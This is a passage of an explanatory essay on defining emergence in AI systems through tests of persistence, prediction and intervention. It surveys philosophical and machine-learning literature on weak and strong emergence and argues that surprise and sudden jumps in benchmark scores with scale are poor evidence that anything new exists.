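# Defining emergence in AI systems by persistence, prediction and intervention

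## What "emergence" means and why AI needs a testable definition

Emergence is the appearance of patterns or properties that a system has as a whole but that none of its parts has alone. Physicists use the word for superconductivity, biologists for the behaviour of ant colonies, and economists for market prices. In recent years researchers, journalists and members of the US Congress have applied it to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), confusion over what the term means and implies has hampered these discussions. The confusion matters because some of the claims concern dangerous abilities, such as autonomous hacking, that might appear without warning.

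*Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a review that covers fields from physics to sociology, finds no consensus on what emergence is, how to define it or why it matters. McKenzie's own criterion is novelty, meaning that a property of the whole is emergent if the individual parts do not have it. In physics, this criterion includes temperature but excludes mass and volume, which are just the sums of the parts' masses and volumes. In AI, it excludes almost nothing. No single number inside a language model can write a sentence, so every sentence the model writes would count as emergent. CSET accepts this consequence and calls every ability of a neural network emergent, but it also says the term "often has limited usefulness".

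### Micro and macro descriptions

A sealed litre of air at room temperature holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. A micro description describes a system in terms of its parts. For the air, it would list the position and velocity of every molecule, which takes six numbers per molecule, or about 1.5 × 10²³ in all, and the list would be out of date within a nanosecond. A macro description describes the same system with fewer, coarser variables. Four are enough for the gas: pressure P, volume V, temperature T and amount n. The ideal gas law relates them as PV = nRT, where R is a constant. We can use the law to predict, without tracking any molecules, that heating the sealed litre from 300 to 330 kelvin raises its pressure by 10 per cent, say from 100 to 110 kilopascals.

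The two descriptions are connected by a coarse-graining, a rule that assigns many micro states to one macro state. Suppose a gas had four molecules. Energies of 1, 2, 3 and 6 units and energies of 3, 3, 3 and 3 are different micro states, but both average 3, so a rule that keeps only the average treats them as the same macro state. A single molecule has no temperature, but the temperature of an ordinary dilute gas is directly related to the average energy of its molecules. McKenzie warns against treating temperature and average energy as identical, because two quantum systems can share a temperature while their particles differ in average energy.

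Coarse-grainings are easy to construct, and most of them are useless. For example, one could sort the states of the gas by whether the left half of the container holds an odd or an even number of molecules. That rule also maps an enormous number of micro states onto only two macro states, but it gives an engineer no information about the pressure.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) defines emergence from the perspective of complexity science. At minimum, a system must have organised itself so that a new, often smaller description "screens off" the microscopic details, meaning that once the macro state is known, the details add little or nothing to predictions of the macro future. This definition does not require a sudden change. Engineers build bridges without quantum mechanics, and economists forecast recessions, imperfectly, from unemployment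 and interest rates without tracking every individual. Physicists call a theory that works at such a level an effective theory.

### The parts of a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its input is text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is a probability for each token that might come next. Numbers called weights, or parameters, determine the function, and a large model has billions or trillions of them. They start out random, and during training an algorithm repeatedly adjusts them to make the token that actually comes next in the training text more probable. Programmers choose the structure of the network and the learning procedure, but they do not enter facts by hand, such as that apples grow on trees.

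This process reduces a quantity called the training loss. For a single token, the loss is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so the loss is 2.30 if p was 0.1 and 0.69 if p was 0.5. The average loss over a large body of text measures how badly the model predicts.

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while turning an input into an output. A finished model's weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, while its activations differ with every text. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, whereas a prompt changes only the activations. The difference matters for experiments because retraining a model, rewording its instructions and directly overwriting some of its activations are separate kinds of intervention.

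A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, and takes actions towards a goal. Several agents can exchange messages and work as a group.

"Micro" and "macro" are relative to the system under study. A macro-variable is a quantity defined on the whole system or a large part of it. Within one model, the weights and activations are the micro level, and a macro-variable might be a "persona direction", a pattern across thousands of activations that tracks the character the model adopts in its replies. Within a group of agents, the individual agents are the micro level, and the group's error on a shared estimate is a macro-variable.

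### Three uses of the word in AI

Krakauer and colleagues sort claims of emergence in language models into three kinds. One kind is a sharp improvement in a specific capability as the model or its training data grow, a usage popularized by a 2022 paper. The standard example is three-digit addition, where smaller models almost always fail and a much larger one mostly succeeds. This claim is about the shape of a performance curve, and a jump in that curve is weak evidence that the system has become a different kind of thing. McKenzie illustrates this with liquids and gases. Density jumps when a liquid boils, but a liquid can also become a gas without a jump if temperature and pressure change along a different path, and he considers the difference between liquid and gas one of degree.

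Other authors call an ability emergent because nobody trained the model for it specifically. Krakauer and colleagues cite such claims about numerical understanding, analogies and legal reasoning. Whether these claims hold depends on what the training text contained, which outsiders typically do not know. A model that seems to reason about a new case may have seen a near copy of it in training. Krakauer and colleagues also suggest that language data may in effect program a model, in which case the resulting abilities would be better called "learned".

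The third usage concerns what forms inside the network. In the best-known case, researchers trained a model called OthelloGPT only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that its activations represented the board. The claim, which did not involve any increase in scale, was that the network had formed a compact internal model of what generated its data. Krakauer and colleagues find this the most promising kind of evidence, but they note that another team described the internal model as a large "bag of heuristics", and they see only weak evidence that the representation produces the legal moves.

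Some of these claims can be true when others are false. A capability can rise smoothly and still rest on an internal world model, and it can jump for mundane reasons. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a program that works only when its last control loop is in place. Performance jumps when the loop is added, but nothing has emerged. *Let's talk about emergence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also points out that many academic papers use "emerge" in the dictionary sense of becoming known or starting to exist, without drawing on any theory of complex systems.

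### The complaint that the word explains nothing

In his 2007 essay *The Futility of Emergence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, criticised the use of "emergence" as an explanation. He argued that the usual definition (high-level behaviour that arises from the interaction of many low-level elements), taken literally, fits everything above the level of a quark. Calling a market crash emergent is then about as informative as saying it is not a quark. He also argued that learning that intelligence is "emergent" does not let anyone make new predictions. He suggested deleting the word from a sentence, or replacing it with an older non-explanation such as "magic", to see whether anything is lost.

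John Heil, a philosopher at Washington University in St. Louis, wrote in *The Last Word on Emergence* (2023) that the themes behind talk of emergence are "largely lacking in merit". In October 2025 the Institute of Art and Ideas published his article *Emergence explains nothing and is bad science*. In it he observes that philosophers also disagree about causation, but hardly anyone doubts that causation occurs, and they agree on examples of it. Rival accounts of emergence, by contrast, seem to describe entirely different phenomena. He also argues that believers in emergence mistake gaps in explanation for gaps in reality. If scientists cannot derive one set of phenomena from what they know about another, that is first of all a fact about their knowledge. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters, an outlet critical of materialism, Heil says sceptics accept that a complex system has powers its parts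 lack, but deny that these powers are anything "over and above" the parts, organised and interacting as they are.

*Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, defends the word by arguing that "consciousness is an emergent phenomenon" conveys something that "consciousness is a phenomenon" does not. It does, but only that the whole has properties its smaller parts lack, and Yudkowsky's complaint was that this is true of nearly everything. *Emergence Spirals*, a later post, makes a stronger case because it concedes that people overuse the term and insists that some things must fail to qualify.

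The better reply comes from Yudkowsky's own essay. He objects to the noun "emergence" but accepts the verb in "X emerges from Y" when Y is a specific model with working parts, as when chemistry arises from interactions between atoms according to quantum electrodynamics. So the phrase has content once the speaker names X, Y and a test. One report on a team of ten AI agents might state only that cooperation emerged. Another might state that a division of labour (X) emerged from the messages of ten agents with identical instructions (Y), and that if the experimenter replaces three of the agents, the division should re-form within twenty messages. The second report is useful because it could turn out to be false.

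A testable definition sidesteps Heil's argument rather than refuting it. The definition picks out one phenomenon, and the others need their own names. It also doesn't claim that anything exists over and above organised parts, so Heil's sceptic could accept every test result. Philosophers use the term "strong emergence" for the bolder thesis that the facts about the parts leave some properties of the whole unsettled, even in principle. A test of prediction or control does not depend on that thesis.

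### A working definition

An operational definition is a stated procedure whose result decides whether a word applies. For example, a clinic might define fever as a thermometer reading above 38 °C. This definition may be crude, but two nurses can apply it and agree, and it will rule out fever in some patients.

*An Operational Definition of Emergence*, a chapter of a philosophy thesis, proposes a testable definition and applies it to the membrane potential, the voltage across a nerve cell's outer membrane. The definition requires that emergence be measurable and that including it in an explanation yield new ways to intervene. On one account, the voltage is a property of the whole membrane that gives the local electric fields a power they would otherwise lack, the power to open and close the cell's channels. To test this, an experimenter would have to remove the voltage and keep the fields.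 No experiment can do that, because the field is by definition the negative gradient of the potential, so the membrane potential does not qualify as emergent.

That verdict depends heavily on the procedure. The thesis requires the whole to influence its parts beyond what the organisation of the parts explains. Without that requirement, the case for calling the membrane potential emergent looks much stronger, since physiologists routinely hold a membrane at a chosen voltage and record the currents that follow. Two operational definitions can therefore disagree, but a reader can see exactly where they differ.

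For AI systems, a definition by tests alone would let in too much. Krakauer and colleagues point out that every engineered system has to screen off irrelevant microscopic detail. The "add" function of a calculator is stable, predictable and easy to control, and nobody calls it emergent, because a designer put it there. The working definition therefore begins with a restricted list of candidates, all of them patterns that no one specified directly:

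- unexpected generalisation, where training on a narrow task changes behaviour in situations that the training examples did not cover, in a way the trainers did not foresee;
- recombination, where a model puts separately learned skills together in a combination absent from its training;
- transfer, where something learned in one setting improves performance in another;
- coordination, where several agents settle into a joint pattern that no single agent's instructions contain.

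A candidate counts as emergent if a macro description of it passes tests of persistence, prediction and intervention. The gas example includes one candidate that passes and one that fails.

| Test | Condition for passing | Temperature of the gas | Odd or even count in the left half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The pattern survives over time, under disturbance, or while its parts change | Holds steady in an insulated container through countless collisions | Flips each time a molecule crosses the middle |
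| Predictive leverage | The macro description predicts more accurately, or as accurately at lower cost | Gives the pressure from a handful of numbers | Gives no help with the pressure |
| Interventional leverage | Setting the macro-variable changes behaviour in a foreseen way | Heating by 10 per cent raises the pressure by 10 per cent | Adding one molecule flips the count, with no measurable effect on the pressure |

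In this scheme, surprise only helps researchers notice a candidate. A surprising reply fails the persistence test if it disappears when the user rephrases the question, and coordination that everyone expected can still pass all three tests.

The three tests come from separate literatures. The prediction test comes from physics and complexity science, which look for simpler descriptions of a system that still predict its behavior. The intervention test comes from the philosophy of scientific explanation, and the persistence test from the study of systems that keep their form while their parts are replaced. Combining them is a working convention, not any one author's theory. Each test is a matter of degree, so the definition stays vague unless experimenters decide beforehand how long a pattern must last and how large a gain in prediction or control counts.

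Krakauer and colleagues would reserve the word "emergence" for cases where successful performance goes together with a new coarse-grained representation inside the network. They argue that outward behaviour cannot show whether a trained system has reorganised internally. The working definition is looser because it also allows macro-variables outside any one network, such as the error of a group of agents. It can therefore cover coordination, but a pattern may qualify before anyone knows the mechanism that produces it.

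## Why surprise does not show that something new exists

When developers fail to predict what their own model will do, that is a fact about the developers, and it takes a further argument to show that the model has acquired something beyond its weights and arithmetic. Some people nevertheless draw that conclusion. Daria Kim (2024), in *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?*, collects phrases from public discussion of AI that lean this way, including "a mind of its own", "magic" and "alchemy".

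### Measuring surprise

Surprise is a mismatch between what happened and what a particular observer expected, given what that observer knew. In information theory, an outcome that the observer gave probability p carries −log₂(p) bits of surprise. An outcome the observer thought certain carries 0 bits, and each halving of the probability adds 1 bit.

Suppose Ana and Ben forecast whether a new model will solve a programming problem. Ana puts the chance at 2 per cent and Ben puts it at 50 per cent, and the model solves it. Ana's surprise is −log₂(0.02) = 5.6 bits, slightly more than she would get from seeing a fair coin land heads five times in a row. Ben's is 1 bit. A technician who watched the model solve the same problem yesterday, and so put the chance at 99 per cent, has a surprise of about 0.01 bits. All three forecast the same event, so the differences in surprise must come from the forecasters.

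The training loss is the same quantity in different units (1 bit equals 0.69 units of loss), calculated from the model's probabilities instead of a person's.

An outcome can carry many bits without having an extraordinary cause. If someone tosses a fair coin twenty times, whatever sequence comes up had a probability of about one in a million and carries 20 bits, yet nobody thinks the coin has changed. People feel surprised when an outcome seems both improbable and meaningful, and both judgments depend on the person.

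Surprise also depends on how far a person has looked into the matter. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, uses the example of red and green paint, which mix to a dull brown. Most people accept a little basic chemistry as the explanation and would not call the brown emergent. A physicist who tried to trace the mixture down to its quantum-mechanical interactions would find the task difficult. On Rizi's account, the surprise people associate with emergence often reflects where they chose to stop asking questions.

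### A definition that requires surprise

Some researchers accept all this and make surprise part of the definition anyway. In 1999 Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, proposed a test for their own field, which builds lifelike systems in software and robots. They complained that an accounting program that misbehaves sends its programmer to the debugger, while a society of simulated creatures that misbehaves gets written up as "emergent behavior", often without anyone looking for the cause. Their test has three conditions:

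- Design: someone built the system by describing local interactions between its components, in a language L1.
- Observation: an observer who fully knows the design describes the behaviour of the whole running system, in a different language L2.
- Surprise: the causal link between the L1 rules and the L2 behaviour is not obvious to this observer.

The four systems they tested included a simulated wasp colony, Langton's ant and a wall-following robot. The wasps place bricks according to a lookup table of local brick patterns, and the colony builds structures that look strikingly like real nests. Langton's ant walks over a grid of black and white cells, repainting each cell it lands on and turning left or right according to the colour it found. After many moves it starts to build a "highway", a repeating strip that extends forever in one direction. The wasps and the ant both passed the test.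 The robot has one rule for avoiding obstacles and another for seeking walls, and together these make it follow walls. It failed because anyone who knows the two rules can readily work out what they will do together.

The remaining case was a flock of simulated birds. Each bird avoids crowding its neighbours, matches their average heading and steers towards their average position. The flock parts around obstacles and joins up again. Ronald and colleagues write that this was a clear case of emergence when it first appeared in 1987. They thought one could argue that by 1999 it no longer qualified as emergence, because animators had used the technique so widely that it had stopped surprising anyone.

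The test has merits. It is operational, and Ronald and colleagues modelled it on Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by whether a questioner can tell it from a person. Because the observer must know the design, the test excludes surprise that comes only from not having read the rules. It also gives little weight to momentary astonishment, since Ronald and colleagues ask how hard the observer must work to connect the rules with the behaviour, and whether the surprise survives that work. They suggest that an author who thinks of emergence as departure from a model should write down expectations before running the experiment, a standard that few claims about AI systems would meet.

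In *Surprise versus unsurprise* (2001), Ronald and Sipper later applied the test to neural networks that classify patterns such as handwritten characters. L1 is the language of neurons, connections and weights, and L2 is the language of inputs and the classes assigned to them. An observer who knows every weight still cannot fully explain how the network classifies characters it has never seen, or predict its answers without doing the exact computation. Ronald and Sipper concluded that the classifiers are emergent.

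Between 1987 and 1999 nobody changed the birds' three steering rules, and the flock moved as it always had, but its behaviour stopped counting as emergent. This is consistent with the view of Ronald and colleagues, who say openly that the diagnosis depends on how sophisticated the observer is. Vega and Nowzari (2025) go further in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, arguing that "emergence" and "swarm" are ultimately subjective terms that depend on what an observer can see and already knows. Emergence can be defined this way, but then calling a behaviour emergent partly describes somebody's understanding, and it cannot also serve as evidence that the system contains something new.

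### The argument from surprise to novelty

People rarely write the inference out in full. Let M be some macro-level behaviour, such as a model's ability to solve a kind of problem that nobody trained it on. The argument then runs:

1. Observers did not expect M.
2. So nobody can derive M from the micro description.
3. If nobody can derive M, the micro facts do not fix it.
4. So M is something new in the world.

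The conclusion is that a property exists which the micro facts don't determine, a claim of ontological novelty. Each step in the argument needs checking.

The claim that nobody can derive M is incomplete until it specifies what the derivation may start from. If copper and zinc are placed in sulphuric acid and joined with a wire, a current flows. A chemist whose theory contains no laws about batteries can't predict the current from the properties of copper, zinc and acid, but adding those laws makes the prediction routine. Whether M can be derived also depends on which facts about the parts are allowed. If too few are allowed, such as the voltage of each battery in a circuit but not how the batteries are wired together, even ordinary results can't be derived. If too many are allowed, everything can be derived trivially, since "forms a transparent liquid when combined with oxygen" could be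 listed among the properties of hydrogen. A report that M was unpredictable is therefore relative to a theory and a list of facts, and a better theory might make M predictable.

The physicist Sean Carroll and Achyuth Parola make a related complaint in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* (2024). They point out that it is hard even to say precisely when something is impossible to derive, because it may just be that nobody has derived it yet.

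There are also counterexamples, the best known of which come from the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and every other cell dies or stays dead. In a horizontal row of three live cells, the middle cell has two live neighbours and survives, while each end cell has only one and dies. The dead cells directly above and below the middle each have three live neighbours, so they come alive. The row becomes a column, which turns back into a row at the next step by the same reasoning.

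A slightly larger pattern of five cells, the "glider", repeats its shape every four steps, each time one cell further along the diagonal. The rules don't mention movement, so a newcomer may well be astonished when the shape moves across the screen, but anyone can derive that movement from the rules on squared paper. In *Varieties of Emergence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2002) treats patterns like these as the clear case of something unexpected that nonetheless follows from the rules and the starting position.

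**Derivation by simulation.** A defender of the argument might look for cases that are harder to work out than gliders. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau 1997) describes one from the same game, the R pentomino. This is another five-cell pattern, and it throws off debris and gliders as it spreads. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows forever is to run the rules step by step, which shows that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

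Bedau builds his definition on such cases. A macro state is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules for the parts and the external conditions, "but only by simulation". The external conditions include the starting state and anything that enters the system from outside. Bedau insists that even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to go through the steps, though she would finish sooner, so the definition does not depend on human limits.

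The Game of Life also has a stronger kind of unpredictability. Conway proved that one can build a general-purpose computer out of its patterns. Because the halting problem for such computers is undecidable, no single procedure can tell for every starting pattern whether it will eventually settle down. Yet the rules and the starting pattern still fix the state of every cell at every step.

Critics dispute whether Bedau's definition of weak emergence describes the world or only what we can know about it. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection by the philosopher Jessica Wilson that a definition based on what one can derive must be epistemic, or about knowledge, whatever Bedau intended. Bedau holds that weak emergence is an objective fact about how much computation a result needs. On both views the micro facts fully determine the result, so the dispute does not support the argument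 from surprise.

Chalmers and Bedau define weak emergence differently, which causes some confusion. For Chalmers, a high-level phenomenon is weakly emergent when it is unexpected given the principles of the lower level, so a surprised observer has found weak emergence. On Bedau's definition, the pattern produced by the R pentomino is weakly emergent even if the observer has already watched it run and expects every step. Bedau's definition is more useful for AI because whether a pattern counts as emergent doesn't depend on who is observing it.

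The step from "M is not derivable" to "M is not fixed" holds almost by definition if "not derivable" means that no being could deduce M, even given all the facts about the parts and all the laws that govern them. This is because some being with that information could deduce anything the facts and laws fix. Chalmers calls a phenomenon that is underivable in this sense strongly emergent. But surprise shows at most that certain people had not managed to derive M from what they knew. The argument seems plausible because it uses "cannot derive" to mean human failure when it starts from surprise, and impossibility in principle when it concludes that the micro facts do not fix M.

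The philosophers who take strong emergence most seriously do not base it on surprise. C. D. Broad, who gave the idea its classic form in 1925, wrote that one cannot deduce a whole's emergent properties "even in theory" from the most complete knowledge of its parts in isolation or in other wholes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes this as an epistemological criterion for what Broad intended as a metaphysical condition. Jaegwon Kim writes in *Supervenient and Yet Not Deducible* (2009) that, on the metaphysical conception, emergent properties are not new because they surprise us or because we cannot predict them. They are supposed to be additions to what exists, with causal powers of their own.

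Broad also held that the parts and their arrangement completely determine the whole. Whenever silver and chlorine combine in the right proportions and relations, he said, the result has the properties of silver chloride. But he denied that one could deduce those properties from silver and chlorine separately. He thought the law connecting the compound's properties to those of its elements was, "so far as we know", unique and ultimate. On his view, then, the parts determine the whole through an extra law, which the laws of the parts do not imply. Jaegwon Kim thinks emergentists need the parts to determine the whole in some such way, because if a property turned up at random when its supposed basis was present, it would be hard to say that it emerged *from* anything. He also suspects that "determined but not deducible" may be incoherent.

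Broad was wise to add "so far as we know". Over the next few years, physicists worked out quantum mechanics, which gave chemists a way to calculate the properties of compounds from electrons and nuclei. Hardly anyone now thinks silver chloride needs a basic law of its own. Vega and Nowzari draw the general lesson that people may call some things strongly emergent only because they don't understand them, in which case the classification will change as understanding grows.

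Surprise is only very weak evidence that something new exists. Suppose someone initially gives a one-in-a-million chance that a certain behaviour involves something the micro facts leave open, and assumes that such a thing would always surprise observers. Suppose also that ordinary software, which contains nothing of the kind, surprises observers in one case out of five. Seeing a surprise then multiplies the odds by 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5, to about five in a million. The numbers are invented, but any realistic choice gives a similar result, because systems often surprise people who know their rules completely.

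### Deriving the output of a neural network

A small network shows what derivation involves in AI. It has two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and two inner units. Unit A computes x + y. Unit B computes x + y − 1, replacing a negative result with 0. The output is A − 2B.

| x | y | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

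The network detects "one or the other but not both", which neither inner unit does alone. The arithmetic fully determines this result. A language model does the same sort of arithmetic with billions of weights. Nobody could follow it all on paper, but a computer derives the model's output from it every time the model runs.

Language models add chance, because the network only supplies probabilities for the next token and a program then draws one. If "yes" has probability 0.7 and "no" has 0.3, the program might generate a number between 0 and 1 and choose "yes" if it is below 0.7 and "no" otherwise. Such numbers usually come from a formula that starts from a value called the random seed. The same seed produces the same draws, so the weights, input and seed together determine the output.

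Daria Kim accepts that exact reproduction may be infeasible in practice when a system takes its randomness from a physical source, though she still considers the underlying computation deterministic. Processors that add many numbers in parallel can also add them in a different order on different runs, which changes how the results are rounded and occasionally which token is chosen. Neither complication supports the argument for novelty. Bedau's definition counts accidental events as external conditions, so a full derivation includes the actual random draws and order of addition among its inputs. If an agent reads a web page during a task, the text of that page is also an input.

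The same reasoning applies to training. The starting weights, the training text, the order of the examples and the learning algorithm determine the finished weights. Even an ability that surprised everyone at the end of training was therefore derivable from them by running the training.

It is less clear whether such an ability is weakly emergent in Bedau's strict sense, which requires that simulation be the only way to derive it. Nobody has shown this for the abilities of language models in general, and researchers may find shortcuts, such as extrapolating from smaller models. Daria Kim classifies the predictive capacity of neural networks as weakly emergent on the looser ground that the numbers in the network and the rules for combining them fully determine it. Chalmers likewise lists neural networks among the systems whose high-level behaviour one could deduce from the low level, perhaps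 with great difficulty.

### What strong emergence would require

A network's behaviour would be strongly emergent only if it depended on something that the weights, the input, the random draws and the hardware's arithmetic do not determine. It is not obvious that this idea makes sense. As Carroll and Parola explain the difficulty, a theory of how each part behaves also predicts how a large collection of parts will behave. Either those predictions are wrong, in which case the theory of the parts was wrong all along, or they are right and the collection's behaviour follows from the theory, leaving nothing to call strongly emergent.

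Carroll and Parola nevertheless describe a coherent way out, which they call "augmented" or Type-3 emergence. In this scheme the macro theory contains some variables built from the states of the parts and some that are independent of them. The independent ones affect the parts only in certain large-scale situations. In simplified notation, the state a of part i changes according to

aᵢ(next) = self(aᵢ) + interaction(aᵢ, neighbours) + σᵢ × extra(aᵢ, other parts, b)

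The first two terms give the ordinary effects of the part's own state and of the parts it interacts with directly. In the last term, b stands for the new macro variables, whose values the micro state does not determine. The filter σᵢ depends on the state of the whole system. It is zero when only a few parts interact, as in a laboratory experiment on a handful of particles, and nonzero in special large arrangements. Scientists who studied the parts in small numbers would find their theory accurate every time, but would get wrong answers when they applied it to the large system. If the last term did not contain b, the parts would still determine everything, and the original theory would only have been incomplete.

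The proposal has a definite meaning for a neural network. Suppose a unit receives activations of 0.5 and 0.2 through weights of 0.6 and 0.5. Its sum is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, and an engineer who tests it alone will find 0.40. Under augmented emergence, the same unit with the same inputs and weights might return 0.45 inside a sufficiently large model, because the filter has switched on and b has added 0.05. Two runs with the same weights, inputs, random draws and order of addition could also give different results if b differed between them.

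An engineer could look for this by recording the activations during a run and recomputing each one on another machine. A mismatch that neither rounding nor a hardware fault could explain would be a major discovery. But when people say that a chatbot's answer amazed them, they mean that they had not foreseen the result of multiplications the processor did correctly.

Researchers can also easily mistake an omission for a new variable. Suppose ten agents seem to coordinate in a way that their instructions and messages cannot explain, but they all read and write a shared file that the researchers left out of the micro description. Until the researchers find the file, they could mistake its influence for the new variable b. Once they add the file to the description, the parts and their surroundings account for the behaviour. Carroll and Parola suggest that something like augmented emergence might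 be more natural where the parts are themselves complex, such as cells or people, but a list of micro facts is also most likely to have gaps in those cases.

Carroll and Parola say there is no reason to suspect that such a term exists in fundamental physics, and many reasons to doubt it. Anyone who proposed one would have to show, for instance, that it did not make the equations unstable or break conservation laws by more than experiments allow. Bedau calls strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic". In 1997 he noted that its philosophical defenders kept citing the same few papers, mostly about twenty-five years old, which suggested to him that no active research programme depended on it.

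The strong emergentist's best reply appeals to consciousness rather than behaviour. Chalmers believes that consciousness, meaning that there is something it feels like to be a system, is the only clear case of strong emergence. He argues that a colour-blind scientist could know every physical fact about the brain and still be unable to deduce what it is like to see red. It also seems coherent to imagine a physical duplicate of our world in which nobody feels anything. If he is right, the physical facts alone do not determine the facts about experience, and extra laws of nature connect the two. Recomputing every activation in a network would not refute this view, because it would show only what the network does, and the dispute is about whether the process feels like anything.

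This reply does show that deriving every output of a system can leave some questions about it unanswered. Whether the thought experiments succeed is one of the most contested questions in philosophy. But the reply does not depend on surprise. People have always expected other people to be conscious, and Chalmers's argument would be just as strong if no brain had ever surprised anyone. The reply also doesn't support the usual claims about emergent AI, which concern behaviour such as solving equations, writing exploits and dividing up work. Strongly emergent behaviour would require new influences on the parts themselves. Chalmers considers that idea coherent, but he knows of no compelling example and thinks the most likely place to find one is the measurement process in quantum mechanics.

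### Expected patterns can be emergent

If surprise is not enough for novelty, it is not necessary for emergence either. Physicists have understood the temperature of a gas for well over a century, and they predict it routinely. Rizi writes it as

T = ⅓ m⟨v²⟩ (1 ± 1/√N)

where m is the mass of a molecule, ⟨v²⟩ is the average of the squared speeds and N is the number of molecules, in units that set Boltzmann's constant to one. The last factor shows where the concept applies. With 100 molecules the fluctuations are around 10 per cent, and temperature is a rough guide at best. For a litre of air they are around 6 parts in a trillion.

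We know how to compute temperature from the molecules, when the calculation works, and roughly how large the error is. Temperature still passes the three tests of the working definition, and Rizi counts it as emergent, as do Carroll and Parola. A definition that required surprise would have to exclude temperature, or count it as emergent only for people who haven't yet learned how it follows from the molecules.

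The wall-following robot illustrates the same point for artificial systems. Ronald and colleagues declined to call its behaviour emergent because it was easy to foresee. But suppose the robot keeps following walls when someone rearranges the room, "it stays near the wall" predicts its path about as well as a log of its sensor readings, and moving a wall moves the path. The behaviour would then pass the tests of persistence, prediction and intervention. An engineer who foresaw all of this would understand the robot well, but that is hardly a reason to deny that the behaviour is emergent.

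### What surprise is good for

Surprise carries information about the forecaster's model of the world. A record of many forecasts is much more informative than a single case, because outcomes with a probability of 2 per cent should happen about one time in fifty.

Suppose Ana gave a new model a 2 per cent chance of solving each of 50 programming problems, while another forecaster, Carla, gave it a 20 per cent chance on each. Both treated the problems as independent. The model solves 10. Ana's surprise is 5.64 bits for each problem solved and 0.03 for each one not solved, or about 57.6 bits in total. Carla's figures are 2.32 and 0.32, for a total of 36.1. The difference is 21.5 bits, so the results were about three million times more probable on Carla's forecasts than on Ana's. Ana should revise her estimate of what such models can do, but the results give her no reason to change her view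 of what kinds of things exist.

Before she does so, she should check that the forecast and the result concern the same thing. If she forecast results on one set of problems and the developer reported a score on an easier set, some of her surprise comes from the change of problems. The same is true if the number of attempts allowed or the tools available to the model changed. This is a good reason to follow the advice of Ronald and colleagues and write expectations down beforehand, including the test conditions.

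Surprise that lasts is also useful to engineers. Ronald and Sipper contrast a mail cart that follows painted lines with a cleaning robot whose control program was produced by simulated evolution. The cart's engineer has a theory, ordinary geometry, and knows where it holds. In their imagined example, the cleaning robot picks up 72 per cent of the rubbish, and its designer cannot fully explain how. She expects it to work but is still amazed whenever she thinks about it, which Ronald and Sipper call "unsurprising surprise". They recommend stringently reviewing the testing of any such product before release. One of their examples is the Apple Newton, a handheld computer from the 1990s whose handwriting recognition became a joke in a national comic strip. They add that for other products, such as antilock brakes, such a review could save lives.

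## Why sudden jumps with scale are a poor test

Many AI researchers look for emergence by plotting a model's score on a task against the model's size and watching for a sudden rise, because a curve looks like firmer evidence than an observer's surprise. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still introduces emergent abilities this way, while noting that critics dispute how sudden they are. The curve's shape depends on the scoring rule, on which model sizes researchers happened to train, and on the random numbers that started each training run.

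### The 2022 definition

As developers train larger models with more computation, the training loss falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, that researchers can extrapolate. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) drew attention to how unpredictable models' specific capabilities are, even though their loss is predictable.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They measured scale mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. On their graphs, performance stays near chance until scale reaches some threshold, then rises well above chance. They called this a phase transition, a physics term for changes such as freezing, and concluded that nobody could predict such an ability by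 extrapolating from smaller models.

Three-digit addition is the standard example of a sudden jump with scale. A model with 6 billion parameters solves 1 per cent of the problems, one with 13 billion solves 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion solves 80 per cent. Krakauer and colleagues take these figures from *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci. Most of the roughly 100 papers it covers equate emergence with this kind of discontinuity.

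The definition is still useful in practice as a reminder that failure at one size is poor evidence that a larger model will fail too. For example, the Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on it, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the architectural change that GPT-3's developers had suggested.

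Wei and colleagues say that the scale at which an ability appears isn't a fixed property of the ability, and that better training data might lower it. They date three-digit addition and subtraction to the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, although the larger jump in the survey's figures comes after it. They also report that fine-tuning a model to write out its intermediate steps starts to help with eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters, about 300 times fewer.

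### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, separated two claims in the 2022 definition: that the abilities appear sharply, and that nobody can predict at what scale. They proposed that the researcher's choice of metric could explain both, even if the models don't change abruptly.

Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Under an exact-match rule, the answer earns credit only if all ten are right, which happens with probability p¹⁰.

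| Chance that each token is right | Average number right out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.0006% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.98 | 9.8 | 82% |

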